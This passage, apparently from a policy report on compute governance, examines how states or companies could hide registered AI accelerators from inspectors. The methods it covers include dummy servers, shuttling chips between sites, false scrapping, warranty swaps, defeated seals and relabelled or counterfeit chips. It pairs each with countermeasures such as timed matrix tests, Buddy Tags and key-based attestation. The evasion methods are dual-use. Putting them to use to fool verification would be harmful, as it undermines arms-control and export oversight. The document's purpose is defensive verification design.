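If the allegations are right, the August audit failed partly because the people being inspected controlled the evidence. They chose what to photograph, and a remote auditor couldn't ask to see a different box. The December inspection was a better test because a government officer attended. But the stickers identified servers, not accelerators, and anyone could remove them, so checking them against a list would have shown only that Company-1 still had the stickers.

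In the running example, 2,000 of the 10,000 registered chips have gone to a secret site. Each server holds eight chips, so the declared site should have 1,250 servers, but the host has replaced 250 of them with replicas.

| Check | What the inspector finds | What the host would need to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Count the boxes | 1,250 boxes, as declared | 250 boxes of the right size |
| Read the labels | 1,250 correct serial numbers | The original stickers or good copies |
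| Power the servers on | 250 servers that do not start | 250 working servers, perhaps old ones, and software that reports the expected model |
| Time a set calculation | Old or cheap substitutes take too long | Accelerators about as fast as the missing ones |
| Demand a signed answer from each chip | No valid answer for 2,000 entries | The missing chips' keys, or a live connection to the chips themselves |

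The host could defeat the first two checks at almost no cost. Powering on the servers would expose every replica, and a random sample of twenty would include at least one replica about 99 per cent of the time. In a warehouse that held only replicas, switching on one server would have been enough.

This is harder in a warehouse than in a data centre. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, and a storage building may not have the power or cooling to run many at once. An inspector could still run one or two servers there, which would be enough for a small sample if the inspector chose the boxes and brought the test equipment. A registry could require this of anyone who stores accelerators for long. Boxed chips are the easiest to replace with dummies because nobody expects them to be running.

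A server may start normally with the wrong accelerators installed, and a host that controls the software can make it display any model name. Timing a calculation tests the hardware more directly. A chip with half the speed will take about twice as long, provided the inspector has disconnected the server from the network so it can't pass the work to a faster machine. But every working chip of the same model will pass, including one that nobody enrolled. Only the signed answer ties the result to a particular registry entry, and the strength of that evidence depends on how well the chip protects its key.

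### Genuine chips that move between inspections

A signed answer does not help when the host shows the inspector the registered chip and takes it away afterwards. Suppose the inspector visits the declared site once a year and gives two weeks' notice. The host brings the 2,000 chips back from the secret site, reinstalls them, and lets the inspector test as many as they like. Every chip has the right fuse identifier and signs with the right key. The host then returns the chips to the secret site. If the host loses a month of computing to the round trip, the secret site still has the chips for eleven months of the year.

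This method requires trucks, technicians and enough warning of an inspection, but no technical skill. The inspector can defeat it by giving less notice than the host needs to bring the chips back, or by finding a way to tell whether they left.

A host with several declared sites can also try to have the same chips counted twice. Suppose the 10,000 entries are split equally between sites A and B, and the 2,000 missing chips all belong to B. The inspector visits A on Monday and finds 5,000 chips. The host then drives 2,000 of them to B, which has only 3,000, and on Thursday the inspector finds 5,000 there too. The inspector has counted 10,000 chips, but the two sites hold only 8,000. Fetter and Garwin describe the same problem for inspectors who count missiles at different sites in different months.

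Unlike the first method, this one fails if chips have identifiers that the host can't change. At site B the inspector asks for chips that the registry lists there, and 2,000 of those are at the secret site. The chips from site A can't replace them, because their identifiers don't match the registry's list for site B. The method works only if the inspector just counts the chips, or reads labels that the host can move. If the inspector sent electronic challenges to both sites at the same moment, the host would have no time to drive chips between them.

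### Chips reported as scrapped

A host can also keep a chip but get its registry entry closed by falsely reporting that the chip has failed. The host can then run the chip at a secret site. The chip is no longer expected at the declared site, so the host needs no replica there.

Chips fail often enough that a host could hide false failure reports among real ones. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models describes 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, in which faulty GPUs and their memory caused 220 unexpected interruptions. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have about 900 such faults a year. Many faults clear after a restart, so far fewer chips should need scrapping. But if the host reported 900 chips dead each year when only 300 were, it would gain 600 unregistered chips a year and have 2,000 in a little over three years.

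The draft treaty's rule on certified destruction removes most of the benefit, because a chip reported as dead stays on the host's account until its destruction is certified. The US-Soviet arms control treaty START relied on a similar rule. The United States cut up B-52 bombers and left the pieces in the open so that Soviet, and later Russian, satellites could photograph them. Chips are too small for satellites to check, so someone has to witness their destruction in person.

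The official also has to know which chip is being destroyed. A working chip can report its fuse identifier, but a dead one may not respond even through its test port. A host could then put a working chip's label on a different dead chip, perhaps bought from a repair shop, and the registry would close the working chip's entry. If the official can at least recognise the model, the host has to give up a real package of that model each time, so the number of dead packages it can find limits the fraud. A physical fingerprint recorded at enrolment could link a dead package to its entry, if the fingerprint survived the failure.

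### Warranty exchanges

A host can end up with an extra, unregistered chip by returning the wrong object in a warranty exchange. Suppose it tells the manufacturer that chip 417 has failed and returns a dead counterfeit with the same serial number. The manufacturer ships a new chip, and the registry retires number 417 and enrols the replacement. The registry still lists 10,000 chips, but the host has 10,001 working ones, including the original chip 417, which no longer has an entry.

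Criminals have used this method on a large scale with phones. In a case US prosecutors brought in Oregon in 2019, a student received counterfeit iPhones from China and submitted them to Apple as faulty phones under warranty. Investigators linked the scheme to more than 3,000 claims, and Apple granted nearly 1,500 of them, replacing each fake with a genuine phone. In 2024 a jury in Washington convicted two men over a similar scheme involving more than 5,000 counterfeit phones with copied serial numbers or network identifiers.

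The phones in the Oregon case would not switch on. An Apple representative told investigators that this was critical to the fraud, because staff couldn't examine or repair a dead phone on the spot and so replaced it. Staff could check only its identifying number, which belonged to a real phone still under warranty.

Accelerators are harder to exchange this way. They cost far more than phones, so the manufacturer has more reason to examine each return, and it has fewer customers to track. An Nvidia spokesperson also says the company gives diverted systems no service or support (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*). That policy would not stop a host that makes its claims through a declared site, where the chips are registered and entitled to support. The risk is greatest when the manufacturer sends the replacement before it receives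 the faulty part.

An exchange can also leave an old identity in use without fraud. A manufacturer may repair a returned board and resell it under its original serial number. If nobody has closed the first owner's entry, the registry then shows two holders for one number. A few innocent duplicates like this would help a cheat, who could dismiss a fraudulent one as another clerical error.

A registry can deal with both problems by involving the manufacturer in every exchange. The old entry stays open, and counts against the host, until the manufacturer has received the part and matched its die to the entry. The replacement gets its own entry before it leaves the factory. If the manufacturer resells a repaired part, it reports the new holder under the existing entry.

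### Seals

A seal shows whether someone has opened or moved something since the inspector last saw it. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals on nuclear material and equipment so that inspectors don't have to remeasure everything at each visit. One of its long-serving designs is a metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire. The inside of each cap has unique marks, which the agency photographs before it issues the seal. An inspector later cuts the wire, takes the cap to the laboratory and compares the marks with the photograph, since a replacement cap would have different marks.

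An inspector could seal an AI server's case, or the screws that hold each accelerator module. An intact seal at the next visit would suggest that the same chips had been inside throughout. This would help detect a host that removes a chip after showing it to the inspector, which identifiers alone can't do. But a seal on the case would not reveal that the whole server had been away, so the inspector would also have to fasten the server to its rack or the rack to the building.

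Independent tests give little reason to rely on seals alone. A team led by Roger Johnston at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested more than 200 kinds of seal, from plastic strips to electronic devices, including some used for nuclear safeguards. The team found ways to defeat all of them without leaving signs that a normal inspection would notice. The attacks usually took minutes and used cheap tools. Expensive seals were not reliably better than simple ones. Johnston argued that a seal's effectiveness depends heavily on how people use it, and in particular on whether inspectors know its weak points.

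These results come from practised attackers who could study each seal beforehand. A state host would have the same advantage, and months alone with the seals between visits. But to remove 2,000 chips, it would have to defeat at least 250 server seals, and one visible mistake could expose the operation. Inspectors are more likely to find a mistake if they take a random selection of seals back to a laboratory, as the nuclear agency does with its metal caps.

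Repairs are the larger practical obstacle to sealing servers. At the fault rate Meta reported, a site with 10,000 chips would have two or three GPU faults a day. Even if only a fraction of these required opening a server, the site would soon have many legitimately broken seals, and an inspector could not easily tell which other breaks were suspicious. Seals therefore suit chips in storage better than chips in use. In a working data centre, the registry could keep a sealed stock of spares on site and have an inspector or a camera present when technicians open a server.

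### Short notice and a halt to movement

Inspectors can also shorten the time the host has to prepare. Under START, the inspecting side named a site at short notice, and the host could not move treaty-limited weapons out of it until the inspection ended. A similar rule for chips would forbid moving any accelerator into or out of the named site. In the running example, the host would have perhaps half a day to bring back 250 servers and install them without anyone seeing the trucks arrive.

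The freeze has to cover all of the host's declared sites, including those the inspector doesn't plan to visit, to stop the host from counting chips twice. A freeze at site B alone would come too late if the chips from site A had arrived the night before. The draft treaty also helps by requiring 14 days' notice before any move, so an unannounced shipment of servers would be a violation even if nobody knew where it was going.

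Short-notice inspections are disruptive for an honest host, which may have to interrupt repairs and deliveries and admit foreigners to a sensitive building. In an export case they may also be legally difficult, since the inspector works for one country and the warehouse is in another. But longer notice can give a dishonest host time to prepare. Before the December 2025 inspection, the people in the warehouse knew about the visit early enough to relabel the replicas.

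### The Buddy Tag

Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed a way of tagging weapons without attaching anything to them. States dislike having foreign devices fixed to their missiles or warheads, because a device might damage the weapon or collect information about it. A Buddy Tag stays beside the weapon instead. It works like this:

1. The two sides make exactly as many tags as the treaty allows weapons, and the host keeps one tag near each weapon.
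2. The inspector names a site at short notice, and the host must leave the tags there where they are.
3. Each tag contains a motion sensor, which records whether anyone has moved the tag since the notice.
4. The inspector arrives and counts the weapons. For each one, the host must produce a genuine tag that has not moved.

The motion sensor is essential because without it the host could keep its tags in one place and rush them to whichever site the inspector chose, so that a small stock of tags could cover any number of weapons. If tags can't be moved undetected, a host with 12,000 items and 10,000 tags must leave 2,000 items untagged, and finding any one of them proves a violation. The sensor has to distinguish a journey by truck from the vibration of nearby machinery. Researchers at Princeton University later built a prototype with ordinary accelerometers that are free of export restrictions,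 so that countries could share the design.

The Buddy Tag would make label-swapping pointless for AI chips, because the chips would need no labels. The host would only have to show one tag per chip or, more practically, one per server. Tags would also survive repairs better than seals, since a technician can open a server without disturbing the tag beside it.

However, the Buddy Tag enforces only the upper limit on the number of chips. In the running example, the host can leave all its tags at the declared site, with 250 of them beside replicas. The tag count will be correct, and an inspector will discover the missing chips only by finding the secret site, where they will have no tags. This may be enough for a treaty with some means of finding undeclared sites, but an export regulator would still have to test the hardware next to each tag.

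The tags must also be impossible to copy. This is easier for tags than for accelerators, because the inspecting side can help design the tags, keep them simple, and take a few home at random to check that they are genuine.

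## Counterfeit and relabelled accelerators

Prosecutors say the replica servers in the Supermicro-linked case did not work. A host that expected a closer inspection could fill its racks with real electronics, such as older chips engraved with the name of a newer model. Electronics makers have dealt with such fakes for decades, and an inspector could use many of their tests.

### Seven kinds of counterfeit

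*Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (Guin, Huang and colleagues, 2014) sorts counterfeit chips into seven classes. Recycled and remarked chips account for more than 80 per cent of incidents.

| Class | What someone has done | What it could do to a registry |
|---|---|---|
| Recycled | Taken a chip off a used board and sold it as new | Bring a chip back into use after its entry has closed |
| Remarked | Put a false name or grade on a real chip | Let a weak chip fill a strong chip's entry, or let a strong chip pass as a model that needs no entry |
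| Overproduced | Made more chips than the designer ordered | Create working chips with no entry |
| Out of specification | Sold a chip that failed its factory tests | Create weaker chips with no entry |
| Cloned | Copied a design and made it without permission | Create chips with no entry, or substitutes for registered ones |
| Falsely documented | Forged a chip's certificates or history | Hide what a shipment contains |
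| Tampered with | Altered the chip, its package or its firmware | Make a chip report a false identity |

"Cloned" here refers to copying a design, which is different from copying the identifier or key of one registered chip.

Recycling already happens with restricted accelerators. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) describes independent repair shops in China that salvage chips from the dead boards of banned GPUs. These chips are genuine and may still work well, even if a registry has closed the entries for their boards.

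Chips that fail factory tests are also a bigger concern with accelerators than with simpler parts. The die of Nvidia's H100 has 144 processor blocks, but the server version uses only 132, which lets Nvidia sell dies with a few defects. A die with too many defects to meet this standard might still be useful for training, so rejected dies belong in the factory's record too.

### Who could make a working copy

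A forger making a working copy of an H100 would need a plant able to print 80 billion transistors on an 814-square-millimetre die, stacks of very fast memory, and a factory able to join the memory and the die in one package. Only a handful of companies can do each of these jobs, and they would probably recognise the design. A counterfeit accelerator will therefore nearly always be a dead unit, a weaker or older chip, or a genuine chip under a false name.

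This argument is weaker against a state that controls an advanced plant such as SMIC's, because the state could give its chips any name and fuse identifier. Copying the H100 would still be difficult. The state would have to obtain Nvidia's layout and rework it for a different manufacturing process, and the resulting chip might well be slower or use more power.

Even a perfect copy would do little to help a host hide chips. Suppose a state makes 2,000 perfect copies, installs them at its declared site and moves 2,000 genuine chips to a secret one. The secret site gains 2,000 chips' worth of computing, but the state could have achieved that by sending the copies there directly, without deceiving anyone at the declared site. So a substitute is worth making for this purpose only if it is cheaper or less useful than the chip it replaces.

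A home-made chip could meet that condition if it did well in the inspector's test but badly in real training, perhaps because it broke down often or had slow links to other chips. The state could then leave the home-made chips at the declared site and use the better ones in secret. The inspector could guard against this by varying the test, running it for longer on a few chips, and including work that several chips have to share.

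The bigger danger is a state that controls the plant where the genuine chips are made. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) notes that a foundry with the layout can make extra chips to the original specification, which it calls overproduction. Testing may not reveal these chips. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) proposes a test for memory chips that should recognise a design copied in another factory, because each factory's process leaves its own variations. The same test might miss overproduced chips, since they share both the design and the factory with the genuine ones. An inspector would have to catch overproduction by counting wafers in the plant, as Shavit proposed.

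### A weak chip posing as a strong one, and the reverse

A host can use a false model name in two ways. It can give a registered chip's identity to a worthless unit so that the real chip can be moved elsewhere. Or it can disguise a controlled chip as an uncontrolled model so that nobody expects the chip to have a registry entry.

US prosecutors allege that smugglers relabelled Nvidia GPUs in a case uncovered by Operation Gatekeeper, the $160 million smuggling investigation that Cankaya cites. A Houston businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, also describes the charges against Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York. People working for Gong allegedly replaced Nvidia's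 labels on GPUs in several US warehouses with the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN". The export papers listed the goods as generic computer parts. Gong was still awaiting trial in January 2026. The $160 million relates to Hsu's exports, and the office does not say how many GPUs carried the false name.

A performance test is little help in detecting a strong chip relabelled as a weaker one. Most counterfeiters do the opposite, for instance by selling a commercial part as a military one, and a demanding test will expose them. But a strong chip can pass any test meant for a weaker one, and its owner can slow it down to match its label. To find a disguised H100, a customs officer would have to inspect the hardware itself or read its fuse identifier.

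Relabelling a chip is less useful to a smuggler if the chip was enrolled in the registry at the factory. A false label may still get an enrolled H100 across a border, but the last holder recorded in the registry will have to produce the chip at the next inspection, so the smuggler also needs a substitute. Without factory enrolment, a new label may be enough to keep the chip out of the registry permanently.

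### Fake graphics cards

The best-documented fake accelerators are gaming cards, especially Nvidia's RTX 4090, which is also useful for AI. Most known cases with data-centre GPUs have involved dummy servers or genuine chips under false names. The gaming-card frauds are smaller, but they show how convincing a fake can look from the outside.

In June 2025 a Chinese repair technician opened four faulty RTX 4090s that a customer had bought for 10,000 yuan ($1,392) each. Three contained chips from the older RTX 3080 or 3090, engraved with the newer chip's name, according to Thubron's *Repair technician finds three of four RTX 4090s were fakes*. None of the three worked. The technician recognised one as a fake from the position of a QR code that the forgers had left in place.

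heise online's *Almost perfect forgery* describes a better fake that reached an American repair shop. Someone had mounted an older chip on a genuine RTX 4090 board and relabelled both the chip and its memory. The repairer, who regularly moves GPUs between boards, did not immediately notice. A microscope then revealed a spot of glue and some missing components. He thought that only a graphics-card factory could have done work of this quality.

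It is unclear whether the older chip could have worked in that board. TweakTown's *There's a new GeForce RTX 4090 scam* calls the two models pin-compatible, meaning their electrical contacts match, while heise online says they are wired differently. The card showed no picture, so it could deceive only a buyer who did not test it.

Other forgers have not used a real processor. TechSpot's *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies* (2026) reports that a Chinese dealer paid 1,500 yuan (about $221) for a card with a plastic die and fake memory. The date code on the die suggested it came from 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project* reports that in October 2026 a Russian repairer examined another RTX 4090 with a dummy die. A customer had bought the card for about $350 as a repair project.

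Some of the empty boards may come from the AI trade. According to heise online, workshops move the chips and memory from gaming cards onto new boards for AI data centres, partly because of export restrictions. They can then sell the old boards, which are nearly worthless. This would be a serious problem for a registry of boards, because an old board fitted with a dummy chip could still pass as the registered card until someone switched it on.

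A host could avoid that test by claiming the board was broken. The draft treaty keeps broken chips on the register, so a host could store hundreds of fakes as "failed units awaiting repair". Inspectors should therefore physically examine broken units and question any site that has many more of them than expected from its fault records.

### The counterfeit Cisco switches

A fake can also pass an electronic check of authenticity. In autumn 2019, an IT company upgraded the software on its Cisco network switches, and some of them stopped working. The failed switches were suspected counterfeits. *The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich, 2020) describes how the security company F-Secure compared two of them with a genuine switch.

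Cisco's switches check that their software is running on authentic hardware. F-Secure found that one counterfeit switch had got past these protections through an undocumented flaw in a security component. The counterfeit switch's main software file was an exact copy of Cisco's, with the same hash, so an inspector who checked only that file would have found nothing wrong.

The other fake had accepted the upgrade and reported that the new software had a valid signature. The hardware then failed a test run by the software, and the device no longer worked as a switch. Going back to the old version did not repair it. F-Secure found no sign of a backdoor for spying and concluded that the forgers had bypassed the protections only to make the product work.

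The case shows why an inspector should not treat a valid software signature as proof of genuine hardware. It also suggests a manufacturer can expose existing fakes by changing its checks in a later update, though a host could avoid this by never installing the update. The fakes had only small visible differences from the genuine switch, such as white port numbers instead of grey and a missing holographic sticker on the circuit board.

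The forgers could sell a working switch because a switch does not need the most advanced silicon. A counterfeit accelerator that defeated an identity check the same way would still have to match the real chip's performance.

### Examining a suspect chip

A laboratory usually starts with tests that leave the chip intact. For an accelerator, the examination might go like this:

1. The inspector removes the heat sink and examines the package and die under a lens or low-power microscope. Traces of an earlier marking, scratches or solder residue suggest that someone has renamed the chip or taken it from another board. The typeface, date code and position of small components should match those on a genuine unit.
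2. An X-ray shows the number, size and position of the dies inside the package. It would easily distinguish an H100 from a gaming chip, because the H100 has a larger die with memory stacks beside it. Similar chips are harder to separate. TweakTown gives the die areas in the RTX 4090 forgery as 628 and 608 square millimetres, so if both dies were square, their sides would differ by only 0.4 millimetres.
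3. Electrical tests measure properties such as power consumption and signal delay, and then check whether the chip can do everything its model should. Ideally, the laboratory runs the same tests on a known genuine chip.
4. A performance and memory test shows whether the chip is as fast as its claimed model and has as much memory.
5. If doubts remain, the laboratory can open the package and look at the circuits. Markings built into the circuit layers are much harder to change than a name engraved on the surface. However, reaching them usually destroys the chip.

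Guin and colleagues conclude that no single test can detect every kind of counterfeit. Reported success rates also tend to apply to one narrow question. In one experiment they describe, a program learned to distinguish new microprocessors from used ones using 49 electrical measurements. It classified all 313 chips correctly at every stage of ageing. But the "used" chips were the same chips, artificially aged in a factory test, not counterfeits from the market.

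This would have limited value for a registry, since most registered accelerators are supposed to be in use. It could still expose a salvaged chip that a host presented as a new spare. Estimating exactly how long a chip has been in use would be harder, because most ageing happens early. In one simulation that Guin and colleagues cite, signals along a circuit path slowed by about 10 per cent in the first year but by only 17 per cent over four years.

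### A test that a weaker chip cannot pass

A host can change a chip's name much more easily than its speed. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) designed timed calculations for cases in which an inspector trusts neither the server nor the GPU. Their main aim was to estimate how busy a GPU is, and they describe the results as indicators rather than proofs. The same calculations could help an inspector check a GPU's model.

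The most relevant computation is matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in large AI models. The inspector sends a fresh random number, which the GPU uses to generate two large matrices, A and B. The GPU then multiplies them and must return the result, C, before a deadline.

The inspector can check whether C is the product of A and B without repeating the multiplication. They choose a random list of numbers, r, and compare A(Br) with Cr. If C is correct, the two match apart from small rounding errors. For n × n matrices, the multiplication takes about 2n³ operations and the check about 6n², so when n = 20,000 the check takes about 6,700 times fewer operations.

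Suppose an inspector requires 1,000 multiplications of this size, about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations in total. At the peak speeds that Nvidia publishes for 16-bit arithmetic, the minimum times are:

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 | 16 seconds |
| A100, the previous generation | 312 | 51 seconds |
| H20, a reduced version made for China | 148 | 108 seconds |

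Real chips run below their peak, so the inspector might allow 30 seconds for an H100. Neither of the other chips could finish in time on its own. The inspector should test all eight chips in a server at once, because otherwise several slow chips could share the work of a fast one.

In a second test, Monfared and colleagues fill the GPU's memory with data and time how long the GPU takes to hash it. An H100 can read its 80 gigabytes in about 24 milliseconds. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes would have to keep the other 56 in the server's main memory and fetch them over a link that carries at most about 64 gigabytes a second, which would take almost a second. The memory test alone would not expose an H20, which has more memory than a standard H100 and reads it faster, so the inspector needs both tests.

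#### Recognising a model by how it behaves

Small differences in how GPUs round numbers can also help identify them. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) identified the type of GPU from an AI model's outputs, with 83.9 to 100 per cent accuracy when they could see the model's internal workings. But a host might be able to fake this evidence. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) exactly reproduced AI outputs across several Nvidia GPU variants by emulating them in software. An inspector could make this harder by setting a deadline, since emulation probably takes longer than running the calculation normally.

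A GPU's processor blocks also read nearby memory slightly faster than memory on the far side of the chip. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measured these delays using ordinary software. An older V100 behaved as one memory region. On an H200, the processor blocks divided into two groups of 66, and reading from the other group's side took 31 extra clock cycles. On a B200, they divided into two groups of 74, matching its two dies, and the extra delay was 30 cycles.

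This test could also help detect a powerful chip labelled as a weaker one. A slowed-down B200 would still have two dies, and the pattern might remain visible. But the evidence is limited, because Alpay and Alpay tested only five GPUs, all rented from cloud providers, and did not try the method on cards altered to defeat it. They also report 100 per cent accuracy in distinguishing two GPUs, but these were different models, so the result is little evidence that the method can tell apart two chips of the same model.

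### Testing thousands of chips

An inspector could run the electronic tests on every working chip at a large site. Alpay and Alpay's measurement takes about 2.5 seconds per GPU, so testing 10,000 chips one after another would take about seven hours. It would take much less time if servers ran it simultaneously. The matrix test would take each server half a minute. The main burden on the host would be the interruption to its normal work.

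Laboratory tests are much slower. According to Guin and colleagues, examining a chip in detail with an electron microscope can take several hours. At three hours each, 10,000 chips would keep one microscope busy for more than three years. Even sampling could be slow if few of the chips were fake. If 100 of the 10,000 were fakes, an inspector would need to examine about 300 at random for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

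It would make more sense to run the electronic tests on every working chip and send those that fail to the laboratory, along with a sample of the units that the host says are broken. Disguised chips are harder for customs officers to catch, because any shipment of computer parts could contain them. Officers could X-ray a sample of shipments and open those in which the dies or memory stacks do not match the declared model.

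## How a chip proves its identity with a secret key

A timed calculation can show that a unit is as fast as an H100, and an X-ray can show that it contains the right dies, but neither shows which H100 it is. A fuse identifier does, but any device can repeat that identifier, whereas a chip can use a device identity key without revealing the key.

Engineers call the method challenge and response. At enrolment, the registry stores the chip's public key beside its fuse identifiers. At an inspection, the chip signs a new random number with its secret key, and the inspector checks the signature with the stored public key.

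In a toy example of a system called RSA, the chip's public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. The inspector sends the number 4. The chip multiplies seven 4s together, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 16, as its signature. The inspector multiplies three 16s together to get 4,096 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the number originally sent, so the signature is valid. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private key, but doing the same is infeasible when the number has 600 digits. Nvidia's chips use elliptic curves, which involve different arithmetic, but the private key still signs and the public key still checks the signature.

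### Copied passports

Electronic passports show the difference between copying data and copying a key. A passport's chip holds the owner's details and photograph, with a digital signature from the issuing state. *ePassport validation roadmap tool system requirements*, from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, says border systems must at least check this signature, a step called passive authentication. The check detects altered data, but a forger can copy all the data and the signature onto another chip, which will pass.

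States can add a further check against cloned passport chips. In one version described by the Privacy by Design Foundation, the border terminal sends the chip a random challenge, usually eight bytes long, and the chip uses its private key to compute the answer. Eight bytes allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ different challenges, so a forger who had recorded a billion of the genuine chip's answers would have about one chance in 18 billion of already having the answer to the next challenge.

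The copied data include the genuine chip's public key but not its private key, so the clone can't answer the challenge. The forger could put a new key pair on the clone, but the new public key would not match the state's signature. Reaz and Wunder (2025) explain in *A Comprehensive Framework for Building Highly Secure, Network-Connected Devices* that passive authentication would detect this change. A registry likewise needs both a challenge to show that the device has a private key and a registry entry to show whether that key is the right one.

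### Nvidia's scheme on the H100

Nvidia designed its attestation scheme for cloud customers, who want evidence that a rented GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware before they send it private data. The company keeps much of the design secret. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a paper for the 2026 MLSys conference, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the scheme from patents, Nvidia's open-source drivers and messages they intercepted on an H100 server.

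Nvidia burns a device identity key into each H100's fuses during manufacture. As far as Gu and colleagues could tell, only a small security processor on the GPU can read it. That processor and the permanent start-up code are part of the GPU's hardware root of trust. Nothing else on the chip can check whether these parts are trustworthy, so every later claim depends on them. Nvidia's talks and patents differ on which of two security processors produces the signed report. Gu and colleagues note that this doesn't affect security, because a user has to trust both.

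When the GPU starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. It then combines its fused secret with hashes of certain firmware to compute a second pair of keys, the attestation key. The GPU uses its identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key, and uses the attestation key to sign reports. Updating that firmware changes the attestation key, which could make the same chip look like a substitute, so a registry should store the public half of the identity key, which never changes.

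Five certificates connect a report to Nvidia:

| Certificate | Whose key it contains | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | This chip with its current firmware | The chip's identity key |
| Device identity | This chip | Nvidia's provisioner authority |
| Provisioner | The authority that certifies new chips | Nvidia's authority for the model |
| Model | The authority for the model | Nvidia's root authority |
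| Root | Nvidia's root authority | Itself |

The first two certificates come from the GPU and the other three from the driver. A dishonest host could alter the driver and supply a false root certificate, so the verification software replaces the root with its own copy. States already exchange the root certificates for their passports through diplomatic channels, according to the Government of Canada's *Technical information about Canadian ePassport* (2014). Parties to a treaty could do the same with chipmakers' root certificates.

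An inspector could use the scheme as follows:

1. The inspector generates a fresh random number for the GPU to include in its report. A developer's post on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, gives this as the first step.
2. The inspector collects the certificates and checks each signature up to the root.
3. The inspector asks Nvidia's online service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
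4. The GPU returns a report signed with its attestation key. The report has 64 measurements, each containing a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.
5. The inspector downloads Nvidia's signed list of correct values for that firmware and driver, and compares them with the report.
6. The inspector compares the identity key in the device certificate with the one in the registry entry.

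Cloud customers don't need the last step, because any genuine H100 with approved firmware will do. An inspector needs it to tell whether the H100 that answered is the one in the registry entry.

The answer about revocation must also be fresh, because a host could otherwise replay a favourable answer it recorded before Nvidia revoked the certificate. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a reference for its verification software, describes a test that checks whether the reply contains a random number from the request.

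#### What changes when the owner is the suspect

Nvidia's scheme protects a customer from a dishonest cloud company, which may control the server and even remove the GPU. It does not protect against attackers who open the package and probe the circuits. Gu and colleagues consider such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. This reassures a cloud customer more than an inspector, because a state with 10,000 chips can sacrifice some while learning to extract a key.

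An inspector also depends on Nvidia after the sale. Intel offers a service for verifying Nvidia GPUs, and customers can run the verifier locally, but verification still relies on Nvidia for the correct firmware values and the status of certificates. In a treaty, one side might worry that the US government could press Nvidia to revoke the certificates of that side's chips, making genuine chips look suspicious. A registry could limit this power by keeping its own dated copies of keys and firmware values, and by requiring a reason for each revocation.

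### Newer Nvidia hardware and the Caliptra design

Nvidia has kept the general approach for Blackwell, its next generation of GPUs. Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing* describes software that sends evidence from H100s, Blackwell GPUs and the switches between GPUs to the same Nvidia verification service. Driver code that Gu and colleagues examined suggests Blackwell's security processor has taken over more of the start-up process.

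Other parts of an AI server have identities too. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists several network adapters and a recent switch, the NVLink6, that can attest to their hardware and firmware. A registry could record these parts along with the server's accelerators. A host faking the whole server would then need valid answers from the adapters and switches as well. Technicians replace such parts, however, so the registry should treat them as details that may change.

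AMD's server processors also derive a signing key from a secret in the chip and the version of its firmware. The most open alternative is Caliptra, a root of trust that chipmakers can build into their own processors. Microsoft says it established the project in 2022 with AMD, Google and Nvidia. The CHIPS Alliance (2025), an open-hardware group, released the hardware design for version 2.1 in October 2025. Microsoft reports broad adoption, but a company's support for the project does not show which of its accelerators contain the design.

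Anyone can examine Caliptra's published design for mistakes, which is an advantage over Nvidia's secret one. But an inspector would still need evidence that the factory built what the design describes.

A Caliptra chip receives a permanent identity key at the factory, and its later keys depend on its owner's settings and its firmware. Version 2 signs certificates with both a conventional method and one intended to resist quantum computers. This is useful for a registry because its entries may have to remain reliable for many years. The identity certificate nominally expires at the end of the year 9999, and nobody can renew it. The chip therefore keeps the same identity for life, but the maker cannot replace that identity if the key leaks.

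The CHIPS Alliance requires that this permanent identity cannot be altered outside the protected manufacturing step, impersonated by anything except a genuine Caliptra chip, or cloned into another device of the same class, and that the private key never leaves the chip. The alliance says version 1.0 does not fully meet these requirements on its own. The remaining gaps are largely in the factory, where each chip gets its key.

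### From the factory to the registry

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* sets out how a maker could give a chip its identity:

1. After testing the chip, factory equipment puts it into a manufacturing state that allows the programming of secrets.
2. The equipment burns a random seed into the chip's fuses.
3. The chip computes its identity keys from the seed and produces a certificate request containing the public key. It attaches a code that lets the factory detect a forged or altered request.
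4. A hardware security module, a hardened computer that guards the maker's signing key, checks the code and signs the certificate.
5. The equipment moves the chip into its production state, which closes ordinary debugging access. Fuses record the change, so nobody can return the chip to the manufacturing state.

The best time to enrol a chip is straight after it receives its certificate. Shavit would wait until the chip reaches its final owner, but by then several other companies may have handled it. If the chip's public key and fuse identifiers were entered at the factory, the first owner could check that the right chip had arrived. The registry could add the owner's name and location later.

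A chip can generate the seed in step 2 itself by turning electrical noise into random bits, or factory equipment can generate the seed and inject it. Flashbots rejects injection because whoever generates the secret can keep a copy, and gives a secret in Intel's SGX security system as an example of an injected one.

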